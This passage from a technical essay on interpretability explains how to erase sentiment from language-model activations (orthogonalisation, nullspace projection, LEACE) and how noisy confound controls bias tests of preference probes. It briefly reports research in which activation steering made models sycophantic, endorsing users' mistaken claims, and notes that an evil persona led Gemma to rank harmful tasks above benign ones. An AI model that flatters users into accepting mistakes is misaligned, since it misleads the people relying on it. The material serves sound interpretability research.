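where Sxz is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and sentiment. In the example Sxz is (1, 0.6), and weights at right angles to it do give a score uncorrelated with sentiment. The vector (1, 0) is something else, namely the weights of the best linear predictor of sentiment. The two vectors usually point in different directions when the coordinates are correlated, as they are in language models.

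Researchers use "the sentiment direction" for both the difference in mean activations between positive and negative prompts and the weight vector of a trained sentiment classifier. If the labels are binary, the mean difference points the same way as Sxz, the cross-covariance between activations and sentiment labels. Orthogonalising a preference probe against the mean difference therefore makes the probe's scores uncorrelated with the sentiment labels, provided that the mean difference comes from the same prompts. This result isn't guaranteed for coding requests if the mean difference comes from film reviews, or if the classifier's weight vector is used instead.

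Berg and Kaiser cleaned up a vector in a similar way when they built their valence direction. They recorded activations for 96 neutral passages, found the ten principal components (the directions in which those activations varied most), and subtracted them from the difference between the positive and negative means:

v = (I − U′U)(h₊ − h₋)

The rows of U are the ten components, ′ denotes the transpose, and h₊ and h₋ are the two means. The aim was to discard directions that vary a lot in any text, whatever its valence. In this special case, a right angle implies zero correlation because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. This holds only across the neutral passages used to compute the components.

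Orthogonalising one vector against another, a step of the Gram–Schmidt procedure, means subtracting the first vector's component along the second. In 2026 researchers used it to find out why positive emotion makes models sycophantic, or inclined to endorse users' mistaken claims. They suspected that the cause was a desire for approval. From generated stories, they built a positive-emotion direction (the average for happy, loving and proud) and a compliance direction (the average for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing) in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B. Compliance overlapped heavily with positive valence (0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma). The researchers then orthogonalised each direction against the other and steered the models with the results.

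Steering with the original compliance direction raised the rate of sycophantic answers from about 20% to about 80% in Qwen, and from about 17% to about 62% in Gemma. After the positive-emotion component was removed, steering with the compliance direction no longer raised the rate, which in Qwen was about 18%, slightly below the baseline. Steering with the positive-emotion direction still increased sycophancy in both models after the compliance component was removed. The researchers called the separated directions "pure" only in the linear-algebraic sense.

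That caution is appropriate, although a right angle is more useful for steering than for measurement. Adding a vector d to an activation changes the score along another vector u by u·d, so if d and u are at right angles, the score along u stays the same at that layer. Later layers may still turn d into something like positive emotion. If the researchers had used the "pure" compliance vector to score prompts, the scores could still have correlated with positive emotion across those prompts, just as x₂ correlates with x₁.

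### Iterative nullspace projection

Editing the activations, rather than one probe's weights, gives a guarantee that covers every linear probe. The best-known early method comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who wanted to strip gender from word vectors. Applied to sentiment, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the activations, and call its weight vector c.
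2. Replace every activation x with x − (c·x / c·c) c, which makes this classifier useless because its weighted sum is now always zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and project out its weight vector in the same way.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. With a binary label, each round removes at most one dimension. Every new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection that researchers can store as one matrix and apply to representations of new text.

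One round of erasure is seldom enough, because many directions partly predict the same property. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the words most strongly associated with men or with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups of words apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover much of the distinction.

In the two-coordinate example, the first classifier has weights (1, 0), and projecting them out leaves (0, x₂). Since x₂ still predicts sentiment, the algorithm runs again and deletes x₂ too. This removes everything, including x₂ − 0.6x₁, which was uncorrelated with sentiment from the start. The algorithm projects out the weights that best predict sentiment, but it should project out Sxz, the direction along which activations shift as sentiment changes.

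Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. For grammatical dependencies, iterative projection deleted 779 directions and accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Deleting 779 random directions lowered accuracy even further, to 5%, so the fall is not evidence that BERT needs the grammar. Mean projection, which removes one difference of means per class, deleted only 41 directions. Accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after 41 random deletions, so this loss can be attributed to removing the grammar.

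Mean projection also did well in the setting for which Ravfogel and colleagues designed their iterative algorithm. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative algorithm, and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. The iterative algorithm scored better on one standard test of bias in word associations.

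Gilg and colleagues used the same procedure when they repeatedly refitted their preference probe on Gemma, except that the probe predicted utilities instead of gender. Their later probes relied on topic. When the procedure is used to erase sentiment, later rounds could similarly delete topic directions that happen to predict tone in the training prompts.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

An edit linearly erases a concept when no linear predictor of the concept from the edited activations beats the best constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that activations have this property if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For binary sentiment, the average over positive prompts must equal the average over negative ones. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate has zero covariance with the label.

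The proof in one direction replaces each activation with the mean of its class. For any linear predictor and any convex loss (an error penalty whose graph never bends downward), this lowers the average loss or leaves it unchanged. If the class means are identical, the predictor now gives the same output for every prompt, so the original predictor can't have done better than the best constant guess.

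Many edits satisfy the condition, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations, among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. For a single concept the formula is

r(x) = x − Sxz (Sxz′ Sxx⁻¹ Sxz)⁻¹ Sxz′ Sxx⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the mean activation and Sxx is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. It is easiest to read the formula from the right:

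- x − m is the activation's distance from the average in each coordinate.
- Sxz′ Sxx⁻¹ (x − m) is a single number, the sentiment that a least-squares regression would predict from this activation, measured relative to the average.
- Sxz′ Sxx⁻¹ Sxz is the variance of that predicted sentiment across prompts.
- Sxz divided by that variance gives the slopes from regressing each coordinate on the predicted sentiment.

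LEACE predicts sentiment from the activation, regresses every coordinate on the prediction, and subtracts the result. This amounts to residualising the activations on predicted sentiment instead of the label. Residualising on the true labels, which Belrose and colleagues call "Oracle LEACE", changes the activations less. If a linear model explains half the variance in sentiment, for example, the mean squared change is half as large. But Oracle LEACE needs a label for every new prompt, whereas ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting. The activations edited by Oracle LEACE therefore depend on the label as well as on the model.

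In the example, a regression predicts sentiment perfectly as x₁, and the variance of that prediction is 1. LEACE therefore subtracts (1, 0.6) × x₁ and leaves (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁). Writing e for x₂ − 0.6x₁, the methods compare as follows:

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Largest correlation of a linear score with sentiment | Mean squared change | Refitted probe's correlation with utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
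| One projection along the classifier's weights | (0, x₂) | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Iterative nullspace projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | none left | 2.00 | none left |
| One projection along Sxz | (−0.44e, 0.74e) | 0 | 1.53 | 0.45 |
| LEACE | (0, e) | 0 | 1.36 | 0.45 |

The last two edits both delete exactly the direction Sxz, so in any number of dimensions, a linear probe refitted after either edit can produce any score uncorrelated with sentiment and no others. If the probe has a ridge penalty, the results differ a little because the edits stretch the remaining directions differently. LEACE's smaller change matters more when a researcher keeps the old probe or feeds the edited activations back into the model.

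LEACE compares well with iterative projection in both respects. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of iterative projection deleted 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that LEACE performed about as well as mean projection.

### What the guarantee covers

LEACE guarantees that every coordinate of the erased representation has zero covariance with the sentiment labels on the prompts used to estimate Sxz. If the labels are categories, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on those prompts under any convex loss. If sentiment is a continuous score, the guarantee covers only squared error. A linear classifier might still sort the same prompts into "positive" and "negative" better than chance, because zero covariance with a score doesn't imply zero covariance with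 the labels made by thresholding it. Non-linear predictors may also still recover sentiment, and if the labels are noisy, the guarantee applies to the noisy labels.

The guarantee of linear erasure holds for the whole set of prompts but can fail within subsets. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might be unable to recover gender across people from many professions, yet still recover it among the nurses. Likewise, positive and negative prompts could have equal mean activations across all 6,000 of Gilg and colleagues' tasks, yet differ in one direction among the coding requests and in the opposite direction among the recipes. A researcher can treat sentiment within each of the 14 topics as a separate concept and erase all of them together, which removes up to 14 dimensions.

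Belrose and colleagues found a related problem when they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. For a classifier they had already trained to predict professions, the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Differences between women and men within a profession can survive the erasure, and a retrained classifier may rely on them. For the same reason, a refitted preference probe needs its own check for sentiment within each topic.

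LEACE can also overfit when it is fit on too few prompts. Gemma's activations have more coordinates than there are training tasks, so the regression inside LEACE can match almost any set of scores exactly, as can a preference probe without a ridge penalty. The covariances will be zero on those tasks but may be far from zero on new ones. Sentiment labels are easy to get, so the simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on many more prompts of the same kind, including ones without utilities. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens when they erased parts of speech throughout large language models.

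A researcher can also shrink the estimate of Sxx towards a simpler matrix, which makes the predicted sentiment less erratic. The covariances on the fitting data stay at exactly zero, because the formula removes them with almost any matrix in place of Sxx. With the identity matrix, which treats the coordinates as uncorrelated and equally variable, the erasure becomes a single projection along Sxz.

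### Removing language and source from document embeddings

LEACE can work very well when the unwanted property is clear-cut. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied it to text embeddings, the vectors that text encoders produce. These embeddings often put texts from the same source or in the same language close together even when their subjects differ. In embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, for instance, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly.

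Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE to erase the language or source, then repeated the searches. In one multilingual test, the matching document ranked first in 83% of searches, up from 18%. They also clustered congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles and measured purity, or how consistently each cluster covered a single policy area. Erasing the source raised purity from 0.380 to 0.549 for an embedding model called GIST-small. Clustering improved for all ten models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. Performance on unrelated search benchmarks did not drop.

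LEACE suits this problem for several reasons. The labels are exact, because whether a summary is in German or French doesn't have to be estimated. Document similarity here is a dot product, so hiding the language from linear methods removes much of its effect. The Swiss courts' summaries also describe the same cases in each language, so a summary's language is almost unrelated to its content.

Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that content is uncorrelated with the property they erase, and they warn that the projection can distort content when the two depend on each other. Sentiment and utility do not meet this assumption. If Gemma values pleasant tasks more, erasing sentiment may also remove some information about value.

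### Why the fit must stay inside the training data

Fitting the eraser on all the tasks before dividing them into training and test sets can make a new preference probe look much worse than it is, even though the eraser never uses the utilities.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) discovered this problem when they used regression to remove a confound from brain scans. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, they predicted whether 217 people were men or women from the structure of their brains. Men have larger brains on average, and the team wanted to know whether local differences were enough to predict sex without overall size. They regressed each brain measurement on brain size, using data from all 217 people, and trained a classifier on the residuals. In many of the analyses, the classifier did significantly worse than guessing.

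Their simulations show how a classifier can do worse than chance. In an extreme case, utility equals sentiment and a coordinate of the activation is pure noise. Residualising over 5,000 tasks makes the coordinate's covariance with sentiment exactly zero across all of them. If the coordinate happens to have a correlation of +0.02 with sentiment in the 4,000 training tasks, it must have a correlation of roughly −0.08 in the 1,000 test tasks to balance the total. The probe gives the coordinate a positive weight, which pushes its test predictions the wrong way. The error builds up over thousands of coordinates. With 1,000 noise features and a confound that matched the target perfectly, Snoek and colleagues' classifier got every test case wrong.

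For preference probes, this bias would favour the sentiment objection. A probe that tracked value could fail after the erasure only because the researcher had used the test tasks to fit the erasure. Snoek and colleagues suspect that the same bias partly explains why other researchers, after regressing out reaction times, could no longer decode which rule people were following from many parts of the brain.

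The cure is to estimate the regression from the training data alone and apply the same coefficients to the test data:

B = (C′C)⁻¹ C′X for the training set, then X − CB for both sets

Each row of X holds one example's activation, each row of C holds a 1 and that example's sentiment score, and B contains the fitted intercepts and slopes. In cross-validation, each part of the data (a fold) takes a turn as the test set, and the researcher estimates B again for each fold. With B estimated this way, Snoek and colleagues' classifier performed at chance on simulated noise. On the real scans it did worse than without correction, as expected, but stayed above chance. In the published version (2019), they conclude that only this method, of those they tested, appears to control for confounds properly.

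They also tried discarding people until brain size and sex were no longer significantly correlated, which for one type of scan reduced the sample from 217 to 117. Accuracy often went up because the procedure tended to remove people who were hard to classify from their scans, leaving a sample that was too easy. Dropping tasks until tone and utility no longer correlate could inflate a preference probe's accuracy in the same way.

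*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* later compared the two procedures for predicting sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age. Fitting within folds gave better estimates of performance on new data, but results were mixed when the new data came from a different population or the confound had a different distribution. Scaling the confound can also leak information, so *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* standardised its confounds using only training data.

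In Gilg and colleagues' design, an eraser should be fitted on the training tasks, plus any extra labelled prompts from outside the evaluation, and then applied unchanged to the tasks that set the ridge penalty and to the test tasks. When they leave out a topic, the eraser should be fitted on the other 13. The left-out topic is then a different population from the one used to fit the eraser, and its sentiment may shift activations along a somewhat different direction, so some of that sentiment may remain after erasure.

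Checking for remaining sentiment is easy but requires prompts that were not used to fit the eraser. A linear sentiment probe trained on the original prompts will always detect nothing, because LEACE has set every covariance between their activations and the sentiment labels to zero. The researcher should train the sentiment probe on a second set of erased activations and test it on a third. Correlating the refitted preference probe's scores with sentiment on the test tasks is also useful, since the probe could pick up traces the eraser missed.

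## When the sentiment measure itself is imperfect

Every method of removing sentiment starts from a measure of it, such as human ratings, a classifier's scores, or a set of prompts labelled positive and negative. If that measure is noisy, regressing it out removes only part of the sentiment, and a probe that detects only sentiment can appear to pass the test.

### How much a noisy control leaves behind

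A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables after a regression has subtracted from each the part that a third variable predicts. For a probe's score p, the model's choices c and a sentiment measure m, the formula is

r(p, c given m) = (r_pc − r_pm · r_cm) / √((1 − r_pm²)(1 − r_cm²))

where r_pc is the ordinary correlation between p and c, and so on.

Suppose that sentiment fully explains the correlation between the probe's score and the model's choices. Each correlates at 0.8 with true sentiment, meaning the average rating from a very large panel of readers, and they have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Controlling for true sentiment makes the numerator of the partial correlation 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, which is the right answer.

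In practice, researchers have only an approximation of true sentiment. Suppose theirs correlates with it at 0.84, so that its reliability is 0.84², or about 0.7, and its errors are random. It will correlate with the probe's score and with the choices at about 0.67 each, and the partial correlation will be (0.64 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.35. For any reliability R, the example gives 0.64(1 − R) / (1 − 0.64R):

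| Measure's correlation with true sentiment | Reliability | Correlation left after controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

With the measure in the last row, three quarters of the original correlation remains. A researcher would probably conclude that most of the probe's signal doesn't come from tone, even though all of it does.

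### Why larger samples make it worse

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often noisy controls lead to false conclusions. Their first example is ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat in 92% of the runs.

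A standard significance test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni worked out the actual rate for studies of several sizes in which the confound explains the whole association:

| Sample size | Confound's correlation with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.8 | False positives at reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
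| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The largest studies have the most false positives even though their confounds are the weakest. A bigger sample reduces the random variation in an estimate but not its bias. In the earlier example, the leftover correlation is about 0.35 with either 100 or 10,000 tasks, but it is much easier to distinguish from zero with 10,000.

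Preference probes are prone to this problem because studies can easily include many tasks. With 1,000 test tasks, as in Gilg and colleagues' study, any correlation above about 0.06 is statistically significant. In the example where sentiment explains everything, the sentiment measure would need a reliability of about 0.96 to reduce the expected leftover correlation to 0.06, and even then about half of all studies would report a significant effect. It is therefore almost useless to check only whether a probe's correlation with utility stays significant after controlling for sentiment. The size of the leftover correlation and the quality of the control also matter.

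If a preference probe's score and a sentiment score both help predict the model's choices in the same regression, they may still measure the same thing. Two noisy measures of one thing predict better together than either does alone, because their errors partly cancel. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two measures of a single quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the quantity correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, both measures were significant more than 65% of the time. Such a regression would therefore be weak evidence against the shared-representation hypothesis, on which sentiment and value are the same direction inside the model.

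### Erasure tolerates random errors better

Random errors in the sentiment labels affect some ways of removing sentiment more than others. Residualising a probe's scores subtracts a multiple of each prompt's noisy label, so the error in that label carries over into the residualised score. If the labels have a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the covariance between the probe's score and true sentiment remains. Oracle LEACE has the same problem because it residualises the activations on the labels.

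Ordinary LEACE uses the labels only to estimate Sxz, the covariances between the activations and sentiment. If the label errors are unrelated to the activations, they average out over many prompts, and Sxz points in the same direction as it would with perfect labels. LEACE then deletes the right direction however noisy the individual labels are. In the earlier example, a preference probe refitted after the erasure would correlate with the choices at about zero, even if the labels had a reliability of only 0.5. Noisier labels do make each of the thousands of covariances harder to estimate, so the researcher needs more labelled prompts.

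This is an advantage of erasing sentiment from activations over controlling for sentiment scores, but it applies only to random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button. A classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, but it can still make systematic errors. If it scores "kill the process" as hostile, it will probably do so in hundreds of coding requests. That error can be read from the activations and does not average out, so the erased direction will partly represent system administration.

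### How closely sentiment scores match human ratings

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested how well a sentiment direction carries over from one kind of text to another. They used three collections in which people had rated the valence of each sentence on a numerical scale:

- EmoBank has 10,062 sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides.
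- The Facebook collection has 2,895 status updates.
- Fiction4 has 6,300 sentences or lines from Sylvia Plath, Ernest Hemingway, Hans Christian Andersen and Danish hymns.

For each collection, they took the sentences rated at least one standard deviation above or below average and subtracted the mean embedding of the negative ones from that of the positive ones. They then scored other sentences by projecting their embeddings onto the resulting direction.

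The scores' rank correlations with the human ratings fell between 0.64 and 0.70 for every combination of training and test collection. The direction built from Fiction4, which includes hymns, reached 0.66 on Facebook posts, compared with 0.68 for the direction built from Facebook itself. Moving to a different kind of text therefore added little error, and most of the error was present even when the training and test text were of the same kind. The correlations were lower on essays (0.55 to 0.63) and travel guides (0.56 to 0.59), both of which probably resemble ordinary requests to a chatbot more than hymns do.

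The human ratings are imperfect too. Lyngbaek and colleagues report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For valence it was 0.34 in EmoBank, 0.67 in Fiction4 and 0.72 on Facebook. The gap between EmoBank and Facebook is less serious than it looks, because EmoBank has ten ratings per sentence and Facebook has two. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability R of one:

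reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If alpha roughly equals the reliability of a single rating, the averages have a reliability of about 0.84 in both collections. Controlling for ratings of that quality would still leave a correlation of 0.22 in the example where sentiment explains everything.

Because the human ratings are also noisy, correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 slightly understate how well the sentiment direction measures sentiment. Dividing them by the square root of the ratings' reliability gives about 0.71 to 0.77, which corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the direction's scores. Controlling for those scores would leave between 0.42 and 0.47.

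These figures come from a sentence-embedding model with 278 million parameters, and directions from a large chat model would probably do better. But arousal is harder to measure. On EmoBank, where alpha for arousal was only 0.25, an arousal direction correlated with the ratings at 0.36 on held-out sentences. This matters because the figures Peiris reports suggest that preferences may follow arousal more closely than valence.

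### Layer, token and style

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of three Llama models to sort film reviews into positive and negative. On the largest, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the collection of reviews.

Accuracy overstates how well a sentiment measure works as a control. If positive and negative texts are equally common and equally likely to be mislabeled, labels with accuracy a correlate with the true labels at 2a − 1. Labels that are 95% accurate therefore correlate at 0.90, which leaves 0.25 in the example, and labels that are 90% accurate leave 0.39. Reviews are also an easy case because nearly all of them express an opinion, unlike a request to convert a spreadsheet.

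Accuracy also depended on which activations the classifier received. When Di Palma and colleagues used only the last token, sentiment was easiest to read in the middle layers. Combining all the tokens, for example by averaging their activations, usually worked better. On long IMDB film reviews, accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model was 95.8% with the best combination and 92.7% with the last token. The difference was much larger when the classifiers had to recognise which of six emotions a text expressed. Accuracy was 86.9% with the tokens combined at the first layer, but at best 68.9% with the last token.

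Gilg and colleagues' probe reads a single token near the end of the prompt, so a researcher must choose where to measure sentiment. Sentiment for erasure should be measured at the same token and layer as the preference probe, because a probe at that token cannot pick up sentiment that is readable only elsewhere. To score how pleasant each prompt is, it is better to use whichever available combination of tokens and layers measures sentiment best. A researcher who used last-token scores for both purposes would control for a noisier measure than necessary. However, the end-of-turn marker may hold more sentiment than the last word of a review if the model summarises the prompt there.

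The style of a text also matters. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. They had GPT-4o write about both outcomes in four styles (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children. They then subtracted the activation for each negative text from the activation for its positive counterpart in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

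On new events, the average of these differences for each style or audience group closely matched the direction from the training events, with a typical cosine of 0.95 to 0.98. But for a typical single pair, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the remainder is presumably vocabulary, since good and bad outcomes need different words. Some of it varied with style and audience, which Du and colleagues could identify from the remainder better than chance.

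These percentages are easy to overinterpret, but 17% is a strong signal, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would account for far less than 1% of the squared length. The result suggests that a sentiment direction is reliable on average, but its errors on individual prompts depend partly on the prompt's formality or intended audience. These errors are systematic, so more data from the same source will not remove them.

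### Measuring the wrong thing

A sentiment measure can be highly consistent and still track something other than sentiment. The standard training material makes this likely. All three of Di Palma and colleagues' positive–negative datasets consist of film reviews, and Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) trained the sentiment classifiers in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* on film reviews or tweets. If reviewers tend to like war films and dislike horror sequels, a direction fitted to their reviews will partly separate war from horror. Du and colleagues wrote matched pairs because positive and negative texts usually also differ in topic, wording and audience.

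Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025), in *TOPol*, show that measuring sentiment can be complicated even within product reviews. They sorted 9,986 Amazon reviews into 14 topics and used the star ratings and activations from Gemma 3 4B to compute a sentiment direction for each topic. They also searched, without using the ratings, for directions that split a topic's reviews into two groups, and found 543 that reappeared when they repeated the search on each half of the data.

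In reviews of consumer electronics, one of these directions separated computer accessories from audio and photography equipment. An independent sentiment classifier scored the audio and photography side as much more positive, perhaps because those customers were more satisfied. A difference in subject can therefore come with a difference in sentiment, although this direction overlapped only slightly with the star-rating direction (a cosine of 0.14). In reviews of reference books, another direction separated words like "waste" and "money" from words like "excellent" and "comprehensive". This direction was nearly at right angles to the star-rating direction, even though the contrast is plainly evaluative.

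Across all 543 directions, closeness to the star-rating direction only weakly predicted how differently the sentiment classifier scored the two groups (correlation 0.24). The correlation ranged from −0.36 in one topic to 0.69 in another. The comparison may exaggerate the disagreement between the two measures, because Gomez and colleagues measured closeness at one fixed layer, while many of the directions separate their groups best at a different layer. Still, star ratings and a sentiment classifier are both reasonable measures of sentiment, and a researcher who controlled for one could leave much of the other in place.

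Errors in the sentiment direction can bias the test either way. If the direction misses the tone of requests, tone survives the erasure and the preference probe looks better than it is. If the direction also carries topic, the erasure removes topic information that predicts utilities, and the probe looks worse than it is. Random error in a control variable, by contrast, biases the test only in the probe's favor, because it leaves some sentiment uncontrolled.

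The difference between a text's tone and the valence the model assigns to it is harder to correct for. When Gilg and colleagues had Gemma act as an evil persona, the preference probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones, reversing its usual order. A probe on the text encoder kept the usual order. The tasks had the same wording under both personas, so no rating of their tone could explain the reversal. This is evidence that the preference probe tracks more than tone. But a subtler objection is that the probe tracks the model's internal positive–negative signal. Tone ratings are a poor control for that signal, because even perfectly reliable ones measure how the text sounds to people rather than how the model represents the task.

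### Using several measures

The simplest remedy for random error is to average several sentiment measures. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging six measures that each have a reliability of 0.4 gives a reliability of 0.8. In the example where sentiment explains everything, this reduces the leftover correlation from 0.52 to 0.26. Reaching the reliability of 0.96 mentioned earlier would take about forty such measures.

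The formula assumes that the measures make independent errors. Two classifiers trained on film reviews will probably both misclassify "kill the process", so the second adds little. It would be better to combine human ratings, a classifier trained on tweets, and a direction fitted to matched pairs like those of Du and colleagues, because these measures have different weaknesses.

### Correcting for the error

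If the researcher knows the measure's reliability R, an errors-in-variables correction can estimate the partial correlation that a perfect measure would have given:

corrected r = (R · r_pc − r_pm · r_cm) / √((R − r_pm²)(R − r_cm²))

With R = 0.7, the numerator in the example is 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.448 = 0, so the spurious effect disappears. But the corrected correlation is very sensitive to R. If the true reliability is 0.7, a researcher who assumes 0.8 gets 0.18, and one who assumes 0.6 gets −0.42.

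When there are several measures of sentiment, a latent-variable model can estimate each one's reliability from how closely they agree, so researchers don't have to guess it. The model treats true sentiment as an unobserved variable that makes the measures rise and fall together, and relates that variable to the outcome. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on personality questionnaires that 604 adults had completed. Two popular questionnaires both measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists regard the two versions of each trait as essentially the same. Ordinary regression suggested that both versions contributed separately to many of 60 kinds of behaviour, but the latent-variable models almost never did.

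The correction reduces statistical power. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a strong confound and estimated how many cases a latent-variable model would require to detect a real effect 80% of the time. For a true partial correlation of 0.2, it required about 200 cases with a perfect control, 400 with a control reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4. For a partial correlation of 0.1, the numbers were 800, 1,600 and probably tens of thousands. Gilg and colleagues' 1,000 test tasks would therefore be enough to detect a moderate effect with a good sentiment measure, but not for a small effect or a poor measure.

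These models cannot correct mistakes that all the sentiment measures share, because the unobserved variable is whatever the measures have in common. If every measure rates coding requests as slightly hostile, the model will treat that error as part of sentiment.

### How unreliable the control would have to be

When there is only one measure of a confound such as sentiment, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and reporting where the conclusion changes. They did this in an analysis of self-reported drug use and two versions of agreeableness. The two versions made separate contributions only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. Their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the apparent finding of separate contributions was not credible.

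For a preference probe, the calculation takes one line. The corrected correlation is zero when

R = r_pm · r_cm / r_pc

Sentiment alone could explain the probe's success only if the sentiment measure's reliability were no higher than the product of its correlations with probe score and utility, divided by the correlation between those two. For Gemma, probe score and utility correlate at 0.87. If a sentiment measure correlated at 0.5 with each, its reliability would have to be as low as 0.25 / 0.87 = 0.29 for sentiment to explain everything. That is below the 0.5 to 0.6 implied by Lyngbaek and colleagues' results, and below the roughly 0.36 implied by their weakest correlation on essays. If the measure correlated at 0.7 with each instead, the threshold would be 0.49 / 0.87 = 0.56, which is an ordinary reliability for a sentiment direction. In that case, the correlation left after controlling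 for sentiment would be weak evidence that the probe detects anything more.

Gilg and colleagues could compute this threshold from data they already have, plus a sentiment score for each task. Judging the threshold requires an estimate of the measure's reliability on task prompts, which they could get by collecting several human ratings for each of a few hundred prompts. Those ratings would establish how well the measure captures tone, but not how well it captures the valence that the model assigns. The reliability of any text-based score as a measure of that valence could easily be below 0.29.

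## Affect that is encoded non-linearly

Linear erasure can leave affect behind even with a perfect sentiment measure. LEACE gives positive and negative prompts the same average activation, but the two groups' activations can still differ in other ways. A neural network could use those differences even though a weighted sum of the activation's entries may not detect them.

### Word tone and negation

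Suppose a model represents a sentence with two numbers. The first, t, is +1 if the adjective is pleasant and −1 if it is unpleasant. The second, n, is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The affect of the sentence is t × n:

| Sentence | t | n | Affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was lovely | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The food was not lovely | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The food was awful | −1 | +1 | −1 |
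| The food was not awful | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, the positive ones have an average activation of (0, 0), halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The negative ones have the same average. Neither coordinate covaries with affect, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged.

A neural network with two hidden units can still recover affect without error. One unit outputs t + n when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −t − n. Their sum is |t + n|, which is 2 for the positive sentences and 0 for the negative ones, so affect equals |t + n| − 1.

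### Equal averages with unequal spread

Suppose that, after erasure, a preference probe's scores are normally distributed around 0 for both positive and negative texts, with a standard deviation of 2 for positive texts and 1 for negative ones. The correlation between score and sentiment is zero. But a researcher who keeps only texts scoring above 2 will select 15.9% of the positive texts and 2.3% of the negative ones, a ratio of about seven to one. With a cut-off of 3, the ratio is about fifty to one.

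The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts would both be mostly positive, and negative texts would cluster in the middle. A classifier given only the score could identify sentiment with 66% accuracy by labelling a text positive whenever its score was more than 1.36 from zero.

In this example, a random positive text outscores a random negative one exactly half the time, because both curves are symmetric. That proportion can change if the distributions are lopsided. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when the groups have equal means, linear scores can still be informative under AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. Suppose every negative text scores 0, while 80% of positive texts score 1 and the other 20% score −4. Both groups average 0, but a positive text outscores a negative one 80% of the time.

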